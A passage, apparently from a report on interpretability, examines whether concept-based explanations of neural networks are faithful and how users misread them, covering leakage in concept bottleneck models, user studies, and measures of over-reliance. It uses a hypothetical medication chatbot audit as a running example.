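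The weighted sum is a fair surrogate only because these networks compute their outputs as a weighted sum in the last layer. Earlier layers have a more complicated relation to the output, and Kumar and Ahuja say their measure doesn't apply there. The measure can therefore show that a "wheel" concept contributes to the score for "van" but not how the network arrived at "wheel". Kumar and Ahuja tested only image networks, and an auditor can't apply the measure directly to an answer that a language model writes one token at a time.

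A good score also does not mean that anyone can understand the explanation. The perfect explanation in the random-concept check has one concept per category, and the concept for "van" is the direction that the network uses to recognise vans. This explanation is completely faithful but circular, because the only reason it gives for the label "van" is that the picture looks like a van.

### Concept values that carry more than their names

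A concept bottleneck model can still mislead readers, even though it calculates its output from the concepts and needs no surrogate. A concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. A radiologist may see that "bone spur" is 0.74 and that the severity follows from it by exact arithmetic, but if the 0.74 also reflects something else in the x-ray, she can be mistaken about the reason for the prediction even when the prediction is accurate.

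In an early demonstration, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021) trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answers were therefore always "no", which is useless for any other task. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

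This worked because a probability also shows how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a slightly higher probability of "4" is a clue to which digit it is. The first network was never trained on the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with random, meaningless concepts.

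In another of their experiments, leakage made up for a missing concept. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no properties, and the task was to say whether at least two were present. A model given only two of the properties should be wrong at least 25% of the time, because those two disagree in half of cases, and the best possible guess is then wrong half the time. But a network with only two named concepts separated the answers almost perfectly, because its values for those concepts had picked up information about the third. Its AUC (a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.999, against 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts.

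*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. Training a value to match a concept label rewards sufficiency but not minimality.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the excess. Let c be a concept's true value, ĉ the model's value and y the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I(c, y) is how much of it disappears for someone who learns c. The leakage from the answer into the concept is

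$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

If knowing whether a bone spur is present removes 20% of the uncertainty about severity, and knowing the model's value for the bone spur concept removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its explanation matches how it reaches its answers. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both scored 1.000 on the concepts and 1.000 on the final answers. They replaced each model's concept values with the true ones and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a final step trained on the true values. One model did equally well, but the other was 67 percentage points worse, so its final step must have relied on something in the values other than whether each concept was present. Correcting such a model's concept values by hand could therefore make its answers less accurate.

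A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a design that predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A reader who took the concepts as the reason for the answer would be even more mistaken about the second model than about the first, despite its far better score.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that judged from photographs of sheep's faces whether the animals were in pain. One of its concepts was the shape of the nose. It labelled six of eleven noses "extended V", but human annotators had marked all six as "shallow U". Each "extended V" label counted towards "no pain". The model had found a visual cue that goes with healthy sheep, so its predictions could be good, but a farmer who compared the explanation with the nose would see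 a different shape.

The latest work on the bird photographs suggests that leakage is common there. Saralajew and colleagues made a network compute each concept value from a small patch of the picture instead of the whole bird. The species accuracy they could recover from the concept values fell from 72% to 43%, which is close to what the human annotations support. The drop suggests that much of the information about the species had come from outside the part that the concept names.

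Even with small patches, the network used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail when every bird of a species had the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers. When they covered the relevant part of the bird, the model's concept values barely changed. The objection to deletion tests applies here too, because covering a wing produces an unnatural picture, but an unnatural picture would more readily explain a large change than almost none.

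*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat leakage as purely harmful. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. With 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five most important values for each species, about as many as two training runs of the model without leakage shared.

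This is a good argument for using such models, but a weaker one for taking their explanations at face value. Five hundred small weights can add up, and the extra 26 percentage points show that the unnamed values matter. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations may be partial and still considers them useful. That seems right as long as the reader also knows they may be partial. He also proposes two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. But Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both and still get worse when someone corrects its concepts.

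### Concepts a model contains and concepts it uses

An explanation can reproduce every output in a test and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose the medication model's internal activity consists of two numbers, a for how dangerous the drug is and b for how long the question is, and its warning score is 2a. In the auditor's sample, people ask longer questions about more dangerous drugs, and a always equals b. She can read b from the activity without error, and the explanation that the warning score is 2b has a gap of zero. Then a parent asks a short question about a blood thinner, with a = 1 and b = 0. The explanation predicts a score of 0, but the model gives 2.

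She can recover the length of the question from the activity, but the model doesn't use it. To find this out, she has to change b while keeping a fixed and see that the score stays the same. But if she learns a direction for "long question" from her sample, the classifier can't separate length from danger and will probably produce a direction halfway between them, about (0.71, 0.71). A push of one unit along it raises the warning score by 1.4, so she could wrongly conclude that the model uses length.

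Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, four of which are useful for deciding what a reader may believe.

| Evidence | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|
| Someone can read the concept from the internal activity | The information is present at that layer |
| The model behaves the same when its activity is replaced with a reconstruction from the features | The features contain what the later layers need |
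| Changing the concept changes the output through the expected route | The output depends on the concept in the cases tested |
| The explanation predicts the results of changes that nobody used to build it | The explanation describes how the model works in those cases |

A readable concept can still be useful. If the auditor can reliably detect "concerns a child" in the model's activity, the hospital could send questions about children to a pharmacist, whether or not the model uses the concept. But the manager can't conclude from the detection that the model takes a patient's age into account when it answers.

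A model can store a concept that a linear classifier fails to find. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two rare yes-or-no features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each feature. A simple nonlinear rule, which treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, is wrong only when both are present, which seldom happens. So if the auditor's linear classifier fails to find "concerns a child", the model may still store the patient's age and use it.

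The manager can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the question instead of the model's internal activity. She can take 200 real questions and change only "my husband" to "my son", so that they are still questions a person might ask. If the warnings then disappear from many of the answers, she can believe that the answers depend on whose dose it is, even if she doesn't know which feature is responsible.

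## How readers misread concepts and what to show them

Suppose the auditor's explanation passes these checks, and 99% of the medication model's answers are cautious. The hospital manager can still form a false belief, because he has his own idea of which details matter and fills in whatever the auditor left out. Two experiments measured how readers handle missing or mistaken detail, but only one used concepts.

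### Judging concepts that don't quite match

Müller tested whether people can tell a harmless loss of detail from a harmful one. Thirty-three people in Dresden, aged 20 to 68, judged 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. Müller told them that an AI had classified each scene as dangerous or not dangerous, but had actually put together the decisions and explanations by hand.

For each photograph, participants first said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw the photograph again with the relevant people highlighted, next to five snippets from other photographs that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, explained their rating and wrote a short label for the concept. The table shows what each of the five kinds of concept contained for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks. The last two columns show averages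 for the scenes the AI called dangerous and for those it did not.

| Kind of concept | What the five snippets showed | Mean rating | When people agreed with the decision | When they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 89 | 37 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 77 | 32 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 78 | 35 |
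| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 | 57 | 22 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 47 | 16 |

Participants noticed when a concept got the tracks wrong. A concept that mixed people on the tracks with people walking away from them scored 23 points lower than a precise one.

Müller expected the generalisation in the second row to score as well as the precise concept and better than the wrong action in the third row. An AI that groups together everybody on the tracks, whatever they are doing, may have learned what makes the scene dangerous, while one that identifies a walking person as standing has made a mistake, even if a harmless one. But the generalisation scored lower than the precise concept, and its rating did not differ significantly from that of the wrong action.

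A study of 33 people can't prove that two ratings are equal, but this one did detect the gap of about six points between precise concepts and wrong actions, so it would probably have detected a large advantage for generalisations too. It may have found none because participants didn't notice what the people in the snippets were doing, or because they noticed and reasonably didn't care, since a person standing on a railway line is in about as much danger as a person walking on it. One rating of how well the AI did its job can't show which explanation is right.

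Their written explanations suggest another reason. People often complained that the snippets were too varied or too unlike the photograph, and nobody complained that a concept was too precise. Some marked the AI down because the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women or children. Müller suggests they may have thought the AI's task was to find the most similar pictures, and so seen any variety as failure. She also points out that even the precise concepts generalised over clothing and time of day, which may have been all the variety people wanted.

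Whether participants agreed with the AI's decision affected their ratings more than the concept did. Averaged over all five kinds of concept, ratings were about 70 when participants agreed and 29 when they disagreed. They rated a concept about clothing higher when they agreed with the decision (47) than a precise concept when they disagreed (37). The instructions allowed them to take the decision into account, so this wasn't a mistake, but it makes a good rating for an explained system weak evidence that the explanation is good.

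The participants' labels show how an error can be hidden from the next reader. These figures cover 31 people, because two others labelled the photographs instead of the concepts. When the snippets all showed the wrong action, 96% of the labels mentioned the relation to the tracks but only 35% mentioned any action. Someone who later read "person on tracks" could not tell that the AI had mistaken walking for standing. For the irrelevant concepts, the snippets had nothing in common except clothing or something similar, yet only 42% of the labels mentioned it. Some participants just wrote "person", which makes a concept about red clothes look sensible.

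Müller asked for a word or short phrase, and longer labels might have included more. Her participants were novices, whereas experienced train drivers pay attention to people's actions and body language. The snippets were tidier than a real method would produce. Some generalisations varied the place or the reason a person could not see the train, so the result isn't only about actions. No concept in the study had the same wrong relation in every snippet, so the study can't show whether people would distinguish a generalisation from a consistent mistake when they care about the detail, such as whose dose a question concerns.

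### Easy explanations and what they leave out

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured readers' false beliefs directly, which low ratings do not do. The study recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read explanations of models that used measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease.

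About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any false belief had to come from how participants read them.

Everyone saw four types of explanation. A feature importance bar chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. A decision surface mapped how one person's prediction would change with two of the measurements. A counterfactual gave, in a sentence, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, such as a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29. The fourth type was the model's architecture, either the equation or the tree itself.

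Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows that BMI matters but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the risk. A map of glucose and BMI can't show that these two matter more than the other five measurements.

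| Explanation | Correct on what it contained | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are a reconstruction from the statistical analysis of Xuan and colleagues. In that analysis, the coefficient for counterfactuals compared with architecture is 0.53, so the odds of a correct answer were e^0.53, or about 1.7, times as high. An accuracy of 39% means odds of 0.39/0.61 = 0.64. The odds for architecture are therefore

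$$\frac{0.64}{1.7} \approx 0.38, \qquad \text{which is an accuracy of } \frac{0.38}{1.38} \approx 27\%$$

Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four types. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but the average participant chose it fewer than two times. By the same reconstruction, participants chose it for about 28% of the questions where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could hardly tell when it was right.

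Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that the easier an explanation is, the more it misleads. The evidence for this is weaker. Participants scored lowest at recognizing what an explanation left open on the two types they understood best and rated easiest. But they did not score significantly higher on model architecture, the hardest type, and did so only on the counterfactual. The study compared just four types, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. People who did well on what the explanations contained were also no worse than others at spotting what was missing. The comparison between models fits the claim better, because readers over-interpreted explanations of the decision tree more often, and a tree looks simpler than an equation.

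The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On questions about what the explanations contained, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. On questions about what the explanations left open, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer", although the difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture. This may be partly because a person who doesn't know the answer might also choose "cannot infer" and report low confidence. Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose it slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

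More educated readers did only slightly better. On the four questions about what the explanations left open, readers averaged about 0.17 more correct answers for each step up a five-step education scale, which ran from no high school diploma to a graduate degree. A manager with a master's degree can therefore still expect to make these mistakes.

None of the explanations in this study used concepts, so applying its results to concept-level explanations is an inference. The inference is small for a concept bottleneck model that lists its concepts by importance, because the list is a feature-importance chart with "bone spur" in place of "glucose". It is larger for a trait description such as "cautious about medication", which is easy to understand but leaves a lot unspecified, including how often the model warns and whether its doses are correct. On this evidence, the auditor should expect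 many readers to assume answers to those questions, some of them confidently.

### Where the false beliefs come from

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that Rozenblit and Keil's participants felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but lost that confidence when they had to write a detailed explanation. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in people given AI explanations, who felt they understood a model but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

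A trait word could easily produce the same illusion. The manager knows what "cautious" means, so he may assume he understands the model. If the auditor asked him to write down how the model would answer a question about a two-year-old's cough syrup, he might notice that he has no idea whether it would name a dose. Such beliefs can also be hard to correct. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an over-simple view from evidence against it.

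Readers also generalise from too few cases. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, people drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested one such generalisation in *EXSUM*, using a model that decides whether a sentence is positive or negative and a standard method that scores each word's contribution from −1 to 1. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words always contribute a lot. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a rule, that every word more positive than "memorable" scores at least 0.48, and found that it was true 3.1% of the time on the rest of the data.

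They judge a rule of this kind by three numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the rule applies to}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{cases where it is true}}{\text{cases it applies to}}$$

$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - \text{chance that a random case's score falls in the predicted range}$$

The "memorable" rule has a coverage of 1.6%, because few words are that positive, and a sharpness of 99.8%, because hardly any word scores above 0.48. Zhou and colleagues had to widen the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1 to raise the rule's validity to 90%. Its sharpness then fell to 28.6%, making the prediction so vague that a word picked at random would fit it 71% of the time.

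Seeing more explained sentences was of limited help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that imitated readers who had seen 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences and turned them into rules about positive words and about stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). With one sentence, the rules were unreliable and depended heavily on which sentence it was. With ten, only one of these rules was valid more than 80% of the time. With 30, the program could do better by making a separate rule for every word it had seen, but that produced over 500 rules, too many for anyone to make sense of. Real readers may be more or less careful than the program. The researchers' own best set of nine rules took about three hours to write and was valid for 89.4% of the words in new sentences, but its ranges were so wide that a random score would fit about 74% of the time.

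Readers can also be misled by the ordinary meaning of the words in a label. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), which studied how members of the public use different forms of explanation, one participant saw the factors that mattered most to an AI's health prediction and concluded that "you could target the biggest factors". People usually take an important factor in their health to be something they should act on, but these factors were only measurements that the model relied on, and changing them might not improve the person's health. The label "cautious" has a similar problem, because calling a nurse cautious suggests good judgement and a stable character, and the auditor measured neither. One interview remark can't show how common such readings are, and none of these studies tested a trait word.

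Words may also make people think more broadly than pictures do. Müller cites research in which people put objects into narrower categories when shown pictures of them than when shown their names. If this carries over to explanations, readers may need both a label and snippets, because they will imagine many situations if they get only the label "person on tracks" and may fix on the details if they get only five snippets.

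The last mechanism is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence to fit it. Xuan and colleagues suggest it as one reason people took the two measurements on a map to be the most important ones, but they did not test this. In the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, rules that started from a sensible belief, such as that stop words contribute almost nothing, had low validity because the belief was often wrong about the model. For example, a range of −0.05 to 0.05 was right for only 64% of stop words. The simulations show that prior beliefs can lead to inaccurate rules, but they don't measure how reluctant people are to give those beliefs up. Müller's result on agreement can't establish whether readers have this bias either, since her participants were free to let the decision influence their ratings. Confirmation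 bias may well affect readers of concepts, but of the four mechanisms it has the least direct support in this evidence.

### What to show beside a label

Xuan and colleagues told people some of what each explanation covered, but most still read too much into both the bar chart and the map. A short description above the bar chart said that it showed how important each measurement was "overall", and the one above the map said that the other measurements stayed the same. The descriptions may have prevented some errors, but the study can't show whether they did, because it had no group without them.

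The auditor could also list what her explanation does not cover. *EUCA* recommends a similar warning for feature importance, that changing an important factor may not change the outcome in the real world. Xuan and colleagues doubt that such lists will help much, because an explanation leaves too much open to list in full and it isn't known whether readers can apply the limits they are given. They suggest supplying the missing information instead. For example, if people keep inferring from a map which measurements matter most, the designer can put an importance chart next to it. This is sensible because it replaces a guess with a fact, but they did not test it. For the medication model, the auditor could measure how many of the doses are correct and put that figure beside the label "cautious", rather than warn the manager that the word doesn't mean "accurate".

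She can also give rates, and the three numbers from Zhou and colleagues are a good starting point. In the invented example, "cautious" applies to all 10,000 answers and is true of 9,900, so its validity is 99%. But suppose the same model adds a warning or a referral to 80% of its answers on every subject. A randomly chosen answer would then fit the description 80% of the time, so the sharpness would be only 20%, and the model would be only somewhat more cautious about medication than about other subjects. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people who see these numbers understand a model better.

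Readers could also misread such numbers in SAEfarer, a program for studying models that sort texts into categories. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes the program with an example model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's internal activity using 6,144 features, which the program lists in a table. For each feature, the user sees how often it is active, a histogram of how strongly, the categories the model tends to predict, and an error rate.

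That error rate is how often the model misclassifies articles that activate the feature. If the rate beside a feature about technology companies is 30%, the model puts 30% of the articles that activate it in the wrong category. A reader could easily think the label is wrong 30% of the time, which the tool doesn't measure. He might also conclude that the feature causes the mistakes, but Kerrigan and colleagues caution that their figures show only a correlation. When the auditor reports a rate, she should therefore state what she counted and out of how many, as in "100 of the 200 answers about children's doses contained no warning".

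Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five PhD students who do research on explaining AI models. Each session took two hours and included a tutorial, practice questions and 30 minutes of free exploration. The students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". They liked ranking features by the model's mistakes, though it wasn't obvious to them how to rank by error rate. The study didn't test whether the error rates or the histograms gave them more accurate beliefs about the model. All five were already familiar with sparse autoencoders, so the results are little evidence of how a hospital manager would find the tool.

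The students' feedback does support linking labels to the raw cases. By default, SAEfarer shows only a few words around the point where a feature is most active, and they often asked to see the whole article. Without it, they couldn't always tell what a feature represented, or whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset had listed the wrong category. When someone copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature did not always respond as it had in the article, because the rest of the article also affected the feature. Experts therefore want to see full cases, but whether other readers would open them, or understand the model better if they did, is untested.

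Two features in the same tool also give good reason to show atypical examples. One feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons and bombs. At lower strengths, it also responded to troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported in Israeli media and a plan for autonomous states. Another feature looked like "space shuttle" from its strongest examples, but at lower strengths it responded to Star Trek fans and to a sentence in which "shuttled" had nothing to do with space. A user who looked only at the default list would label both features too narrowly. Kerrigan and colleagues let the user pick a range of strengths and note that weak activations are usually noisier and less important, so a few examples from the middle of the range may be more useful than the very weakest.

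There is little evidence that readers benefit from such examples. The pilot study of prototypes and criticisms had only four participants. Müller's participants treated variety among the snippets as a fault in the AI, so a manager who sees an exception next to nine typical answers might likewise decide that the auditor's method is sloppy. The auditor should therefore explain why the exception is there and separate it visibly from the typical cases. Müller also proposes teaching readers that it is good for an AI to generalise, and adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to a varied set of snippets to show what they have in common. She did not test either remedy.

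All of this takes up space, and long lists of concepts already tire people. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that understanding can improve with a moderate level of detail and with progressive disclosure, which means showing a simple version first and more detail later. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants shown the model's architecture had the complete model in front of them but were right only half the time, even about what it contained, which is another reason not to show everything at once. But many people will read only the simple version, so the auditor has to include the children's doses there.

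### Rewriting the label

The auditor's original sentence was "The model is cautious about medication." To replace it, she first has to decide what she means by "cautious". Suppose she counts and finds that 6,200 of the 10,000 answers give the information with a warning, 2,900 send the person to a doctor or pharmacist, 800 refuse to answer and 100 do none of these. The 100 are the incautious answers about children's doses. (These numbers are invented.) Her new entry could look like this:

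| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Nearly always warns or refers people elsewhere, but not in half of its answers about children's doses |
| What it does | Of 10,000 answers, 6,200 gave the information with a warning, 2,900 sent the person to a doctor or pharmacist, and 800 refused |
| Exceptions | 100 answers gave a dose with no warning. All were among the 200 about children's doses |
| Scope | Single questions in English. No follow-up questions and no other languages |
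| Not measured | Whether the doses were correct, and whether warnings were stronger for more dangerous drugs |
| Examples | One typical answer of each kind, two of the exceptions, and a link to all 10,000 answers |

The label is longer than before, but the manager can still repeat it to a colleague. It includes the exception, so he'll see it even if he reads nothing else. It also describes the model's behaviour rather than its character. "Warns or refers people elsewhere" is less likely than "cautious" to suggest good judgement, though this too is a guess about readers that needs testing.

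The second row shows the manager that the model gives information with a warning in only 62% of its answers, a narrower claim than "cautious". The old label hid this most completely, because a model that refused 6,200 times and gave a warning 800 times would also have been labelled "cautious" in 99% of its answers.

An entry like this can still mislead, because a reader who learns that children's doses are the exception may conclude that everything else is fine. The auditor may have read only ten answers about pregnant women, which is too few to rule out a problem. She should list the groups she checked and how many answers she read from each. She should also say what the 10,000 questions were, because "nearly always" applies only to them. At a children's hospital where half the questions are about children's doses, about a quarter of the model's answers would have no warning.

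Before she sends the report, she can test the entry with the method of Xuan and colleagues. They designed their pairs of statements so that others could adapt them, and she needs only a few. One pair could be "Half of the answers about children's doses contained no warning", which is true according to the new entry, and "When the model names a dose, the dose is correct", which readers can't infer from either the old label or the new entry. She could randomly assign some of the hospital's staff to read the old label and others to read the new entry, then compare how many in each group mark the second statement "true".

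She would need to test more people than the manager and his deputy. If 75% of readers made the mistake with the old label and 50% with the new one, she would need about 55 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She should also include statements that readers can judge true or false from either version, such as "Most of the answers contained a warning or a referral, or refused to help". Otherwise, readers who had become suspicious of everything and answered "cannot infer" each time would appear to understand the model perfectly.

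## Testing whether readers trust the model too much

If the hospital's staff marked statements about the medication model "true", "false" or "cannot infer", the auditor would learn what they believe about it, but not whether a nurse will give a child the wrong dose because the model recommended it. Researchers often measure reliance by how often people agree with a model, but frequent agreement can mean that people follow it blindly or just that both are usually right.

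### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Suppose a model chooses between two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 70. Two readers see its answers and make the final decisions.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Wrong answers followed | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 70% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% |
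| Over-reliance | 67% | 33% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 14% |

With only two choices, a reader who rejects a wrong answer picks the right one. A therefore makes 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions, and B makes 60 + 20 = 80. The last two rows are

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers followed}}{\text{wrong answers given}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers given}}$$

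Readers A and B are equally accurate, but A follows twice as many of the model's errors as B. If they move to a group of cases where the model is right only half the time, and they behave as before, A will be right in 67% of cases and B in 76%. A concept that hides such a group is therefore more dangerous for A than for B.

A reader who agrees with the model as often as it is right doesn't necessarily have good judgement either. B agrees with the model in 70% of cases, but so would someone who followed it in a random 70% of cases. Out of 100 cases, that person would follow 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and make only 58 correct decisions.

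Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement also can't separate following the model from reaching the same answer independently. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the model's, and count how often they switch. For numerical answers, the "weight of advice" measures how far people move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{model's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

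A nurse who first says 10 ml, sees the model's answer of 5 ml and settles on 6 ml has a weight of advice of 0.8. Whether that is too much trust depends on whether 5 ml was right, so researchers still have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people made decisions with help from a concept bottleneck model. Participants saw the model's answer and, in most groups, its concept values. Some could also change these values with a slider and see the answer update.

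In the first experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only seven of these ten. All the experts had sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

Seven experts changed concept values, in 32 of the 120 cases in total. In the 88 cases without changes, the experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. In the other 32, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that experts who left the values alone trusted the model too much, because their agreement rate of 81.8% is well above the model's accuracy of 70%. They also think that changing values helped experts match their trust to the model's accuracy.

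This conclusion is flawed because the 70% covers all 120 cases, and the experts chose where to use the sliders. If they used them when a diagnosis looked wrong, the model was right on more than 70% of the remaining cases. At the extreme, if it was wrong on all 32 cases where they used the sliders, it was right on 84 of the other 88, or 95%.

Experts could also agree with the model 81.8% of the time without trusting it at all. Suppose an expert never looks at the model's output and is right in 78% of cases, about the average in this experiment. She will agree with the model in 48% of cases if none of her errors coincide with the model's, and in 92% if all of them do because the same photographs are hard for both.

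The published totals allow a better estimate. If m is the model's accuracy, G the rate of agreement and P the accuracy of the final decisions, then in a two-choice task

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{G - P + (1 - m)}{2(1 - m)}$$

Over all 120 cases, the experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time, so

$$\frac{0.775 - 0.783 + 0.3}{0.6} \approx 0.49$$

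The experts' final diagnoses matched the model's on about half of its errors and about 90% of its correct diagnoses. These figures are approximate because the two totals are inconsistent by one case. The experts might have made many of the same mistakes on their own. Nobody diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the experiment can't show how many errors the model caused.

The sliders made little difference to accuracy. Experts who used them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 changes made with the sliders altered the model's diagnosis. Koh and colleagues had shown that a bottleneck model becomes more accurate when its concept values are replaced with the true ones, but they simulated those corrections by computer. The experts' changes generally made the concept values more accurate without improving the diagnoses. Perhaps the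 model weights the concepts differently from a dermatologist, or perhaps its concept values carry leaked information that a correction removes.

The second experiment was larger, with 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. Each played one game of blackjack alone and 14 with a model that suggested a move based on the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the scores. Half the players had an accurate model, and half had one the researchers had deliberately made worse. The table leaves out the two groups that also saw saliency maps.

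| What players had | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, worse model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| The answer and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, but didn't use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing concepts raised accuracy with both models (one-tailed p = 0.042). This is the study's best evidence that concepts help people make decisions, because the researchers decided who saw them. It isn't strong evidence, since each group had only about 13 people and a two-tailed test would give p ≈ 0.08.

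The effect of the sliders is harder to judge, because players chose whether to use them, and only 23 of the 52 who had them did. People who understood the game better, or who noticed that the model had misread a card, may have been more likely to use them. Furby and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from using the sliders (p = 0.27 against players without sliders and 0.195 against those who had them but didn't use them). The labels in one of their tables must be the wrong way round, because it puts slider users behind, at 83.3% against 84.7%, even though every subgroup of slider users in it scored at least 83.4%.

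Players agreed with the model significantly more often when they changed the sliders (86.7% of moves) than when they didn't (77.1%), and the researchers see a risk of over-trust in this increase. But the 86.7% includes moves that matched any of the model's later suggestions, not just its original one. A player who wants to stand can move the sliders until the model suggests standing, and then stand. Agreement with the original suggestion was 76.7%, almost the same as when players left the sliders alone. Players may therefore have changed the model's suggestion to fit the move they already wanted, instead of following the model.

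The paper also gives inconsistent accuracies for the blackjack models. Its description of the models lists accuracies of 98.9% and 81.3% for the suggested moves, but its results section lists 99.8% and 96.4%, which the description gave as the accuracies for the concepts. The worse model's suggestions were therefore wrong in either about 19% or about 4% of cases, and over-reliance means something quite different at each error rate. With either set of figures, players agreed with both models less often than the models were right, which looks more like under-reliance. The better model also made so few mistakes that players had almost no wrong suggestions to follow.

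### Where concepts helped and where they didn't

Concepts did worse in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), a study with 240 participants. The researchers invented two kinds of animal made of blocks. The Peeky has a pair of legs moved in towards its body, and the Stretchy has them moved outwards. When the legs were in between, colour gave a clue, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varied with the position of the legs. A neural network trained on these pictures could therefore learn to use colour and shape as well as leg position.

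The researchers could redraw an animal with only one property changed, so they knew how much each property mattered to the network. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer 41.7% of the time, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background, which carried no information, still reversed it 2.6% of the time.

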